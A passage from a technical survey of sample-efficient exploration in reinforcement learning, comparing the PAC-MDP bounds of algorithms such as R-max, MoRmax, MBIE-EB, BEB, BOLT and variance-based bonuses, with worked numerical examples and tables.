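Szita and Szepesvári removed the extra factor of $S$ with MoRmax, the variant of R-max that keeps collecting fresh batches of samples. MoRmax needs its model to be accurate only for the limited number of value functions the agent has during a run, whereas R-max needs accuracy for every value function the agent might have. The argument works only if the value function is fixed before the agent collects the samples, so MoRmax needs fresh ones. Its "nice" pairs, which serve as $K$, are those where model errors barely affect the current values. As with Delayed Q-learning, the agent cannot tell which pairs these are.

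MoRmax's drawback is its large batch size, which has a constant factor of 1,800 and comes to about 1.2 billion visits in the example. Szita and Szepesvári add that it is unclear whether the agent has to throw its old samples away. They also criticise earlier proofs for overlooking that an agent may stop visiting a pair before it has a full set of samples, a possibility their own lemma allows for.

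Lattimore and Hutter reduced the dependence on the horizon with a modified version of UCRL, an algorithm that considers every MDP compatible with the data and acts on the most favourable one. Earlier proofs used Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for every transition having the variance of a fair coin toss. But errors in a transition probability matter most when the agent stays in the same state for a long time, and in that case the transition is nearly certain and easy to estimate. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and saves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their analysis also makes "known" a matter of degree, because a pair requires more data the more often the current policy is likely to visit it.

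Their upper bound matches the lower bound if every state-action pair has at most two possible next states. For general MDPs, they replace each transition with a tree of two-way branches, which adds another factor of $S$ to the bound.

Model-free algorithms improved as well. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added an exploration bonus to Q-learning and reduced the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in the lower bound. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2020) proved bounds for two more algorithms. The simpler one, UCB-Multistage, updates a state-action pair's estimate at the end of stages that grow longer with more visits. A refined version also keeps a reference value function and uses new samples only to estimate how far the current values differ from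 it, which takes less data. This version matches the lower bound, but only when $\varepsilon$ is below the inverse of some unspecified polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, reach the lower bound whenever $\varepsilon \le 1/(S(1-\gamma))$. Their algorithm gives more weight to its uncertainty, and less to its estimated rewards, where it has little data. Zhang and colleagues had come this close to the lower bound without a simulator five years earlier, for small $\varepsilon$, though Ma and Lee believe they are the first to do so. The advance in *EUBRL* is an explicit condition on $\varepsilon$ that is much easier to meet. The ten-state example, with $\varepsilon = 2$, just satisfies it.

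The table gives each bound without constants and logarithms, along with its value in the example.

| Algorithm | Bad steps | 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ | 32 billion |
| Q-learning with UCB bonus | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^7)$ | 6.4 billion |
| R-max | $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ | 1.6 billion |
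| MoRmax | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$ | 320 million |
| UCB-Multistage | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^{5.5})$ | 72 million |
| Modified UCRL, general MDPs | $S^2A/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ | 400,000 |
| EUBRL | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3) + S^2A/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$ | 80,000 |
| Lower bound | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ | 40,000 |

The order of the bounds depends on the size of the problem. UCB-Multistage's bound grows more slowly with $S$ than the modified UCRL's, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is smaller only with more than about 1,800 states. The table also leaves out constants as large as MoRmax's 1,800, so it is a poor guide to which algorithm would do best on a problem with ten states.

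### Bad steps, regret and bad episodes

Ma and Lee, and Zhang and colleagues, count bad steps slightly differently from Kakade. They judge each step by the value of the agent's current policy if followed forever, whereas Kakade uses a value that includes the effects of what the algorithm would go on to learn. The two values are close when the agent is unlikely to change its policy within the horizon.

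Regret is a different measure. It adds up the losses $V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$ over the first $T$ steps, whatever their size. An agent that loses 0.01 at every step has no bad steps at all for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but its regret after a million steps is 10,000. Another agent might lose 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in between. Its regret after a million steps is only 1,000, yet it never stops having bad steps. As Ma and Lee remark, a good bound on one measure does not imply a good bound on the other. They prove both for EUBRL. Its regret is at most of order

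$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound for regret once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. In the example that is 40,000 steps.

Other recent results use measures other than bad steps or regret. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order $A/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ on the number of samples an agent needs to find one good policy. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ as the optimal rate for learning in episodes of $H$ steps. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) bounds the number of bad episodes for agents that must also satisfy constraints. Episodic results do not carry over to the discounted setting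 because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, an episode can be good as a whole and still contain bad steps.

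## Exploration bonuses and the Bayes-optimal standard: MBIE-EB, BEB and BOLT

An R-max agent that needs 1,000 visits before it treats a state-action pair as known ignores the transitions it has observed there for the first 999, then plans as if its estimates were exact after one more. Comparing their method with E3 in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) remarked that a Bayesian agent does not have to sort states into known and unknown, because its belief already represents how uncertain it is about each one. The agent can weigh the possible gain from exploring against the reward it may lose by doing so, and it can start to exploit before it is confident about every state that matters.

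In their method, the agent estimates the distribution of each action's Q-value by sampling MDPs from its belief and solving them. For each action, it then computes how much it would gain on average from learning the exact Q-value. It gains only if learning that value would change its choice. The agent adds this "value of perfect information" to the action's expected Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum.

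In the two-button example from the start, left always gives 0.6, right gives either 1 every time or 0 every time with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Averaged over the two possible MDPs, the optimal Q-value is 7.8 for left and 7.7 for right. Finding out that right is worth 10 would gain the agent 2.2, and this happens half the time, which adds 1.1 to right's value. Finding out that left is worth only 6 would gain 1.7, also half the time, which adds 0.85 to left's value. The sums are 8.8 for right and 8.65 for left, so the agent presses right. It does so whenever the probability that right gives 1 is above 0.2. The threshold is about 0.13 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 0.6 for an agent that plans in the mean MDP.

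In a small maze with a trap that carried a 10-point penalty, agents using this rule did better than a standard model-based learner because they avoided the trap after a few visits. But Dearden and colleagues did not prove a bound on the number of bad steps. An exploration bonus also lets uncertainty decrease gradually, and it is simple enough to analyse.

### MBIE-EB and the square root

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied two algorithms. MBIE plans in the most favourable MDP that lies within confidence intervals around the data. MBIE-EB, where EB stands for exploration bonus, replaces the intervals with a single extra term:

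$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair. Pairs the agent has never tried keep the value $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because the bonus is part of the reward, an agent will also make a long journey to reach a pair with a large bonus.

The square root comes from sampling error. Each visit to $(s,a)$ yields a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and the quantity $r + \gamma V^*(s')$ has mean $Q^*(s,a)$ and lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ such samples falls more than $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ below its mean with probability at most $e^{-2\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2}$. Strehl and Littman choose

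$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2SAm}{\delta}},$$

which makes this probability $\delta/(2SAm)$, small enough to cover every pair at every visit up to the $m$-th. The bonus then makes up for any likely shortfall, and by induction over the steps of value iteration $\tilde{Q}$ never falls below $Q^*$. The argument needs accuracy for only one value function, $V^*$, so the bonus has no factor of $S$.

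Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but an agent's samples are not quite independent. Suppose state 2 leads with equal probability to state 1, which always leads back to state 2, or to state 3, which the agent can never leave. An agent that has left state 2 $m$ times must have gone to state 1 at least $m-1$ times, so it estimates that transition's probability as nearly 1 instead of one half. Strehl and Littman show that the argument still works because the agent is no more likely to see any given sequence of $m$ outcomes than if it had drawn them independently. In the example, the misleading sequences are rare because the agent seldom visits state 2 that many times.

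The proof still uses a known set, which a state-action pair joins after $m$ visits, when the agent stops updating its estimates for that pair. The threshold $m$ must be large enough that the model is accurate and the remaining bonuses, which total at most $\beta/(\sqrt{m}(1-\gamma))$, are negligible. The bound on bad steps is the same as for R-max, apart from a slightly larger logarithm.

Strehl and Littman therefore needed another way to show an advantage over R-max, and they found one in single-state MDPs. In these, R-max tries every action $m$ times however poor it looks, whereas MBIE stops trying an action once the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the upper end of another action's interval. They left a comparison for general MDPs to future work.

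They also ran experiments of 5,000 steps. In RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream to a reward of 5 or swim upstream to a reward of 10,000, and MBIE, MBIE-EB, R-max and E3 all learned to swim upstream. In SixArms, both versions of MBIE soon ruled out the poor actions, while R-max and E3 either settled too early or wasted many trials. The best bonus constants were 0.4 and 0.8 times the maximum reward, whereas the formula gives about 63 for the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $m = 640{,}000$. The experiments placed no limit on $m$, so the theorem does not cover them.

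### BEB: how much can the agent still learn?

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, changed the comparator. Their algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), aims to do nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of $H$ steps without discounting, and a belief that consists of a table of counts for each pair (a Dirichlet distribution). The agent plans in the mean MDP with the bonus

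$$\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}, \qquad \beta = 2H^2,$$

where $\alpha_0(s,a)$ is the pair's total count, including the counts in the prior. The agent does not update the belief while planning, so the calculation is ordinary value iteration.

A $1/n$ bonus is enough because it only has to cover the value of future learning, which is the Bayes-optimal policy's only advantage over planning in the mean MDP. Suppose the counts for a state-action pair are 3 for state A and 1 for state B, so the mean probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. One more transition to B changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, a total change of 0.3. Kolter and Ng prove that a single observation never changes the mean by more than $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ in total, or 0.4 here. In $H$ steps the agent makes at most $H$ observations, and no return exceeds $H$, so what it learns about the pair can be worth roughly $2H^2/(1+\alpha_0)$ at most.

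MBIE-EB's bonus covers the distance between the estimate and the truth, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while BEB's covers how far the estimate can still move within the horizon, which shrinks as $1/n$. The table compares the two bonuses in the example, with $H = 20$ to match $\gamma = 0.95$ and a prior with negligible counts.

| Visits | MBIE-EB, $\beta = 63$ | BEB, $\beta = 800$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
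| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

BEB starts with the larger bonus, but after about 160 visits its bonus is the smaller one.

The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_H^{\mathcal{A}_t}(b_t,s_t) \ge V_H^*(b_t,s_t) - \varepsilon$$

on all but

$$O\left(\frac{SAH^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. Both values are averages over the agent's current belief $b_t$. The proof treats a pair as known once its count reaches $4H^3/\varepsilon$, and the agent stops updating its belief about the pair at about that point. The bonus for a known pair is at most $\varepsilon/(2H)$, so the bonuses cost at most $\varepsilon/2$ over the horizon. If the agent leaves the known set within $H$ steps with probability at most $\varepsilon/(2H^2)$, the unknown pairs cost at most another $\varepsilon/2$. Otherwise an escape is reasonably likely, and escapes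 are limited in number, as in the proofs for R-max. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet later found errors in this proof, which they discussed with Kolter and Ng and considered fixable.

In the example with $\varepsilon = 2$, a pair becomes known after 16,000 visits, compared with 640,000 for R-max. The bound on bad steps is 320 million, compared with 1.6 billion for R-max, with all unstated constants set to 1. Kolter and Ng attributed the improvement to the Bayesian standard, because the agent does not have to learn the true dynamics. It only needs a belief settled enough that further updates would bring little reward. But they warned that bounds with different comparators are not directly comparable.

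A year later, Szita and Szepesvári proved a bound for MoRmax with the same powers of $S$, $A$, $\varepsilon$ and the horizon as BEB's, but measured against the best policy for the true MDP. Lattimore and Hutter soon improved the dependence on the horizon. A small bound therefore does not require the Bayesian standard, and any advantage has to show in how the agents behave.

### The $1/\sqrt{n}$ limit

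BEB explores too greedily to be PAC-MDP. Kolter and Ng proved that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$ for a constant $\beta$ and some $p > 1/2$. Their example is a choice between two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows that the safe action always gives slightly less than 3/4.

Suppose $p = 1$, $\beta = 1$, and the safe action gives 0.703. The risky action gives a reward of 1 in 14 of its first 22 attempts, when the average would be 16.5. Its estimate is 0.636 and its bonus is 0.045, for a total of 0.682, so the agent switches to the safe action. It then gets no new data about the risky action, so the estimate and bonus stay the same and it never switches back, losing 0.047 at every step.

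A result this poor or worse is not unusual. The typical error of the average after $n$ attempts is $0.43/\sqrt{n}$, and any bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes much smaller than this error. For every $\beta$ and every $p > 1/2$, there is a number of attempts after which the agent has at least a 15 per cent chance of being stuck. A bonus of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a suitable constant can make this chance as small as desired.

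The permanent loss in this example is small, however. For $p = 1$ it is $3/(64\beta)$ per step, or about 0.00006 with the $\beta = 800$ of the BEB theorem. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme and the loss small. The theorem also fixes $\beta$ before $\varepsilon$. The influence of the imagined visits in Kawaguchi's algorithm also falls as $1/n$, yet the algorithm is PAC-MDP if the number of imagined visits is large enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$. A bonus of order $1/n$ can therefore reach any given level of accuracy, but its constant must depend on that level.

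Kolter and Ng tested BEB on the five-state chain, where each action has the opposite effect one time in five. BEB earned more than MBIE-EB when both used $\beta = 2.5$, the best value found for each. With the $\beta$ required by the theorem, 72 for their horizon of 6, BEB did much worse. Kolter and Ng stress that the chain is too small for a rigorous evaluation. They also varied the prior. Weak priors made little difference, but a strong prior that treated all next states as equally likely reduced BEB's reward, because its large counts shrank the bonus and gave the agent a poor model.

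### BOLT: imagined transitions instead of extra reward

BEB adds a bonus to the rewards, which it assumes are known, although the agent is uncertain only about the transitions. The bonus can also be much larger than any real reward. With $\beta = 800$ and a count of 4, it is 160 for a single step, while real rewards are at most 1. (The proof caps the bonus at $H$.) In *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) proposed BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions), an algorithm that is optimistic about the transitions instead.

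For each action, a BOLT agent also picks the next state $\sigma$ it would most like to reach, and plans as if it had seen $\eta$ extra transitions there:

$$\hat{T}(s'|s,a,\sigma) = \frac{\alpha(s,a,s') + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[s'=\sigma]}{\alpha_0(s,a)+\eta},$$

where $\alpha(s,a,s')$ is the count for that transition and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[s'=\sigma]$ is 1 for the chosen state and 0 for the others. Suppose an action has led three times to a worthless state and once to a state worth 10, so its average value is 2.5. With $\eta = 4$, the probability of the good state rises from 1/4 to 5/8 and the value to 6.25. After 400 transitions in the same proportions, the four imagined ones raise it only to 2.57. However large $\eta$ is, the value cannot exceed 10, because the result is always a proper probability distribution.

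BOLT never underestimates the Bayes-optimal value if $\eta = H$, where $H$ is now the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Araya-López and colleagues prove this in an extended version of the paper. In $H$ steps, a Bayes-optimal agent can add at most $H$ real observations to the counts of any pair. At best, all of them lead to the most valuable next state, which is what BOLT assumes from the start.

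With discounting and a Dirichlet belief, BOLT is near Bayes-optimal on all but

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

steps. Araya-López and colleagues call this property PAC-BAMDP, after the Bayes-adaptive MDP, another name for the belief MDP. They also extended BEB's analysis to discounted rewards without freezing the belief, and obtained the same expression with $H^4$ in place of $H^2$. In the ten-state example the agent has to plan 59 steps ahead, and the bounds are about 7 million for BOLT and 24 billion for BEB. Both proofs leave out a factor of $H$ that Strehl and Littman include because a single likely escape can spoil up to $H$ steps before it. This does not affect the comparison between the two, but it makes them look better next to older bounds. BOLT also has to consider every possible next state for every action, so each update takes $S$ times as much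 computation as in BEB.

Araya-López and colleagues compared the algorithms on the five-state chain with three kinds of prior. Under the most informative prior, the agent knows how the chain works except for one slip probability. Under the next, each action has its own unknown slip probability. Under the least informative, the agent has to learn every state-action pair separately. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. The "no bonus" column is for an agent that plans in the mean MDP.

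| Prior | No bonus | BEB, $\beta = 1$ | BEB, $\beta = 150$ | BOLT, $\eta = 7$ | BOLT, $\eta = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown probability | 366.1 | 365.9 | 366.5 | 367.9 | 366.6 |
| One per action | 354.9 | 362.5 | 297.5 | 367.0 | 358.3 |
| Separate pairs | 230.2 | 343.0 | 165.2 | 289.6 | 278.7 |

When the chain has only one unknown probability, every step gives information about the whole chain, and the choice of algorithm hardly matters. When each state-action pair must be learned separately, a well-tuned BEB is clearly the best, but at $\beta = 150$ it does worse than an agent with no bonus. BOLT loses only about 4 per cent when $\eta$ rises from 7 to 150, which is roughly the value its theorem requires. BEB's theorem would require $\beta = 2 \times 150^2 = 45{,}000$, so comparing the two at 150 favours BEB.

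In Marble Maze, a navigation task where the prior encoded which situations behaved alike, BEB did badly at every setting tried. Its best average score was −2.127, against −0.445 for BOLT and −0.590 for the agent with no bonus. Araya-López and colleagues argue that robustness matters more than the best tuned result, since nobody can tune an agent for an environment that is still unknown. They concede that it is hard to predict which algorithm will do better on a given problem.

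Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduce BOKLE in *Bayesian optimistic Kullback–Leibler exploration*. The agent chooses the most favourable transition probabilities within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior mean. The limit on this divergence shrinks as $1/n^2$. Because the divergence grows with the square of small changes in the probabilities, the probabilities themselves can move by about $1/n$, as in BOLT. BOKLE's bound is of order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$, which they equate with BOLT's once the settings match. However, the bound treats the smallest non-zero transition probability in the true MDP as a constant, and that probability may be tiny.

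### Where the two standards part

The two buttons show how much depends on the comparator. As before, trying right once leads to a total of 10 if it is good and 5.4 if it is not. If it is good with probability $p$, the trial is worth on average

$$10p + 5.4(1-p) = 5.4 + 4.6p,$$

and never trying is worth 6. The Bayes-optimal agent tries right only if $p$ exceeds $0.6/4.6$, or about 0.13.

At $p = 0.1$ the trial is worth 5.86, so the agent stays with left and never learns what the untried button does. An R-max agent assumes that the untried button is worth 10 and always presses it. This loses 0.6 with probability 0.9 and gains 4 with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 0.14.

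Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. By the Bayes-optimal standard, the R-max agent takes one bad step and the Bayes-optimal agent takes none. By the true-MDP standard, the R-max agent takes one bad step if the button is worthless and none if it is good. The Bayes-optimal agent takes no bad steps if the button is worthless, but only bad steps if it is good.

The disagreement depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. The Bayes-optimal agent tries right if $p$ exceeds $0.6(1-\gamma)/(1-0.6\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this threshold is about 0.015, so the agent would try right at $p = 0.1$ after all.

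The true-MDP standard has the advantage of not relying on a prior. If the designer chose $p = 0.1$ carelessly, a near Bayes-optimal agent can still receive 0.6 at every step when it could have had 1. Strehl and Littman also proved that a PAC-MDP algorithm has low average loss, where the loss at a step is the gap between the best achievable value at that step and the discounted reward the agent actually collects from then on. A PAC-MDP guarantee therefore also covers the rewards actually collected, once the run is long enough.

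On the other side, Kolter and Ng argue that an agent maximising reward over a limited horizon gains nothing from exploration that cannot increase its reward within that horizon. According to Asmuth and Littman, guarantees for every possible MDP lead agents to explore more than necessary. Designers who assume a narrower class of MDPs usually have to invent a new algorithm, whereas a Bayesian designer can put the same knowledge into the prior. Araya-López and colleagues add that no agent can learn the true MDP exactly from finite data. They call its optimal policy "utopic", whereas the Bayes-optimal policy exists from the start and is only hard to compute.

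This case is strong when the prior reflects real knowledge, as in Marble Maze. It is much weaker for the default prior in the BEB and BOLT theorems, which treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others. Designers use that prior mainly because it makes the arithmetic easy, and few believe the pairs are unrelated. Neither theorem covers the two-button belief, because that belief allows only two possible MDPs and so doesn't treat the pairs as unrelated.

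Asmuth and Littman's own algorithm, BFS3, accepts more general priors. It searches the belief MDP directly, without a bonus, by simulating futures in which the agent's belief changes as it learns. They argue that it is near Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps, provided that the same search would work well in the true MDP and that the posterior becomes accurate after enough samples. In the worst case, the search is exponential. For a combination lock with 30 links and two actions, the agent may have to simulate $2^{30}$ trajectories, about a billion, to plan a path to the prize.

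A prior does not by itself reduce the exploration an agent needs. Lee and colleagues considered Bayesian regret, which averages an agent's losses over the prior but still measures them against the best policy for the true MDP. They strongly believe that bonuses of order $1/n$ would not be enough under this measure, because the Bayesian algorithms analysed this way explore as much as their non-Bayesian counterparts. The buttons example makes this plausible. At $p = 0.1$ and without discounting, an agent that never tries right loses an average of $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ per step, while a single trial loses an average of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. After 14 steps, the agent that made the trial has the lower Bayesian regret.

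## Variance-based rewards and BOSS: posterior spread decides what is known

The BEB and BOLT theorems apply to a prior that treats all state-action pairs as unrelated, but designers often know that some pairs are related. For example, if a robot slips in one corridor, it will probably slip in the next. Sorg and colleagues designed an exploration bonus that can use such knowledge, because it works with any prior that has finite variances. Their agent plans in the mean MDP, and the bonus for a pair depends on how much the MDPs it still considers possible differ on that pair. They compare the agent with the best policy for the true MDP, as in R-max, rather than with the Bayes-optimal policy.

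### Uncertainty about the parameters

For a belief $b$ over MDPs $\theta$, the variances of the model parameters are

$$\sigma_R^2(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)R_\theta(s,a)^2 - R_b(s,a)^2, \qquad \sigma_P^2(s'|s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)P_\theta(s'|s,a)^2 - P_b(s'|s,a)^2.$$

Parameter variances measure how uncertain the agent is about the environment, not how random the environment is. In the two-button example, the right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. If both are equally likely, its mean reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single press reduces this to zero. If the agent knows that a third button pays 1 or 0 by the toss of a fair coin, that button also has a mean reward of 0.5, but its parameter variance is zero from the start. Its payouts will always be random, yet the agent has nothing left to learn about it. The right and third buttons look identical in the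 mean MDP, and only the variance shows which one is worth exploring.

### From Chebyshev's inequality to a bonus

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is far from its mean:

$$\Pr(|X-\mu| \ge \eta) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Here $X$ is a transition probability in the true MDP. It counts as random because the agent treats the true MDP as a draw from its belief. Adding up the bounds for all next states, the chance that any of a pair's transition probabilities is off by $\eta$ or more is at most $\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a)/\eta^2$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\rho$ gives

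$$\eta_P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a)}, \qquad \eta_R = \frac{\sigma_R(s,a)}{\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\eta_R$ is the matching bound for the mean reward. With $\rho = 0.01$, for example, the reward may be off by up to ten standard deviations.

In the worst case, the mean MDP underestimates the reward by $\eta_R$ and the probability of every next state by $\eta_P$. No state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bonus

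$$\hat{R}_b(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\left(\sigma_R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma S}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a)}\right)$$

is enough to make up for the loss. By induction over value iteration, the agent's values are then at least as high as the true ones. The failure probability for the whole run is at most $2S^2A^2\rho$, because there are two error bounds for each of the $SA$ pairs and the agent in the proof makes about $SA$ plans.

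Suppose the right button is good with probability 0.1 and the left one always gives 0.6. The right button's mean reward is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so the agent presses it if $0.1 + 0.3/\sqrt{\rho}$ exceeds 0.6, which happens when $\rho$ is below 0.36. In that case the agent tries the button once, after which the bonus is gone. The Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ never presses it.

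*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) presents the bonus as an example of the more general idea that a designer may want to give an agent with limited planning ability a different reward function from the one used to judge it. Here the agent cannot plan for its own learning, and the bonus makes up for that.

### When a pair becomes known

The agent in the proof counts a pair as known after $C(s,a)$ visits, the number after which, given the prior, the pair's bonus is very likely to be below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$. The agent updates its belief after every step but replans only when a pair becomes known. Unlike R-max, it uses all its data when it replans, including data on pairs that are still unknown.

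A small bonus means the model is accurate, because the bonus was built from the error bounds. When the bonus is below the threshold, model errors change a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the bonuses remaining in the plan add less than another $\varepsilon/2$.

The proof uses the 2006 version of the known state-action MDP, which has the true dynamics on $K$ and gives a one-time reward of $Q(s,a)$ for every other pair. Because the agent receives this reward in full when it takes action $a$ in state $s$, all unknown pairs can lead to the same absorbing state with reward 0.

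Large bonuses can push $Q(s,a)$ above $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the general theorem of Strehl and colleagues requires estimates to stay below a cap on the values. Capping the estimates at $1/(1-\gamma)$ satisfies this requirement, and they remain optimistic because no true value is higher.

Theorem 1 of Sorg and colleagues then says that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the true MDP on all but

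$$O\left(\frac{\sum_{s,a}C(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps. The comparator is the same as for R-max, but the probability has a different meaning. R-max's guarantee holds for each MDP separately. This one assumes that nature draws the true MDP from the agent's prior, and the draw is part of the probability. Take the right button with a 0.1 chance of being good. An agent that never presses it makes no mistakes in nine cases out of ten, so it satisfies the theorem for any $\delta$ of 0.025 or more, even though it does badly forever in the tenth case. If the prior is wrong, the theorem promises nothing.

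### One sample or 370 trillion

The number of visits a pair needs depends on the prior. Suppose the agent knows that the environment is deterministic but not where each action leads. An untried action looks random in the mean MDP because the agent averages over the possible destinations. One try reveals the destination and reduces the variance to zero, so $C(s,a)$ is at most 1. In the example with 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the bound on bad steps is about 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1.6 billion for R-max.

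An R-max designer with the same knowledge could set the threshold to 1 by hand. The Bayesian agent gets this threshold from its prior, and can sometimes learn what an action does without trying it. For example, if a combination lock has two actions in each state and exactly one leads forward, trying either action reveals what both do.

The other case is the independent Dirichlet prior with known rewards, which is the default prior of BEB and BOLT. If a pair has a total count of $n$, the variances add up to

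$$\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a) = \frac{1-\sum_{s'}P_b(s'|s,a)^2}{n+1} \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The bonus therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, like that of MBIE-EB, but it also depends on how the observed transitions are distributed across next states. With a count of 100 split evenly between two next states, the square root of this sum is 0.070. With a 99 to 1 split, it is 0.014, whereas MBIE-EB gives the same bonus in both cases.

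For this prior, Sorg and colleagues find that the bonus falls below a threshold $x$ after $\gamma^2S^2/(\rho x^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ visits. Theorem 1 sets $\rho = \delta/(2S^2A^2)$ and $x = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$, which gives

$$C(s,a) = \frac{32\,\gamma^2S^4A^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 370 trillion visits per pair in the ten-state example. R-max's threshold is about 640,000 if its unstated constant is 1.

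Much of the difference comes from Chebyshev's inequality. It allows for heavy-tailed distributions, so reducing the failure probability by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as much data. R-max's proof uses bounds that fall exponentially with the number of samples, so its threshold contains only $\ln(SA/\delta)$. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises R-max's threshold by 29 per cent and multiplies the Chebyshev-based threshold by 100. The number of error bounds that must hold at once matters in the same way. Together with $\delta$, it contributes a factor of $2S^2A^2/\delta = 16{,}000$ in the example, while the logarithm of 16,000 is less than 10.

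Marchal and Arbel (2017) proved in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* that the tails of a Dirichlet belief are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution with a suitable variance. A transition probability therefore differs from its mean by more than $\eta$ with probability at most $2e^{-2(n+1)\eta^2}$. A bonus based on this bound would reduce the 370 trillion visits to about 150 billion. Extra factors of $S$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ account for most of the remaining gap.

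Chebyshev's inequality has the advantage of applying to every belief with a finite variance, and it is exact for some beliefs. If a belief puts probability $\rho$ on values $\sigma/\sqrt{\rho}$ away from the mean and the rest on the mean, no smaller allowance is enough.

### Can learning about one pair make another harder?

Theorem 1 assumes that sampling one pair never increases the number of samples another pair needs. This is trivially true if the prior treats pairs as unrelated. Sorg and colleagues expect it to be reasonable for many correlated priors too, because knowledge about one part of an environment usually helps with the rest.

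New evidence can increase a variance. Suppose each square of a cave contains a pit with probability 0.2, and an agent standing in a corner feels a breeze, which means that at least one of the two neighbouring squares has a pit. The probability of a pit in each neighbour rises to 0.56, and the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The assumption still holds here because the cave is deterministic, and one step into a square reveals whether it has a pit.

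In a random environment the assumption can fail. Suppose a button pays 1 with probability 0.5 in three quarters of the possible MDPs, and with probability 0.4 or 0.6, equally likely, in the rest. The standard deviation of its mean reward is 0.05. If the threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06, the button counts as known from the start, and pressing it never raises the standard deviation above 0.06. Now suppose a lever elsewhere reveals whether the button's probability is 0.5. One time in four, the agent learns that it is 0.4 or 0.6 instead, and the standard deviation jumps to 0.1. The agent then needs about 25 presses on average to get back below the threshold, but under its rule the button still needs none.

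Such cases cannot be both common and severe. Averaged over the agent's possible observations, new evidence never increases a variance, so the probability that a variance grows at least fourfold is at most 1/4. The assumption is therefore plausible as a rule of thumb, but designers who use a correlated prior would have to check it before relying on the theorem.
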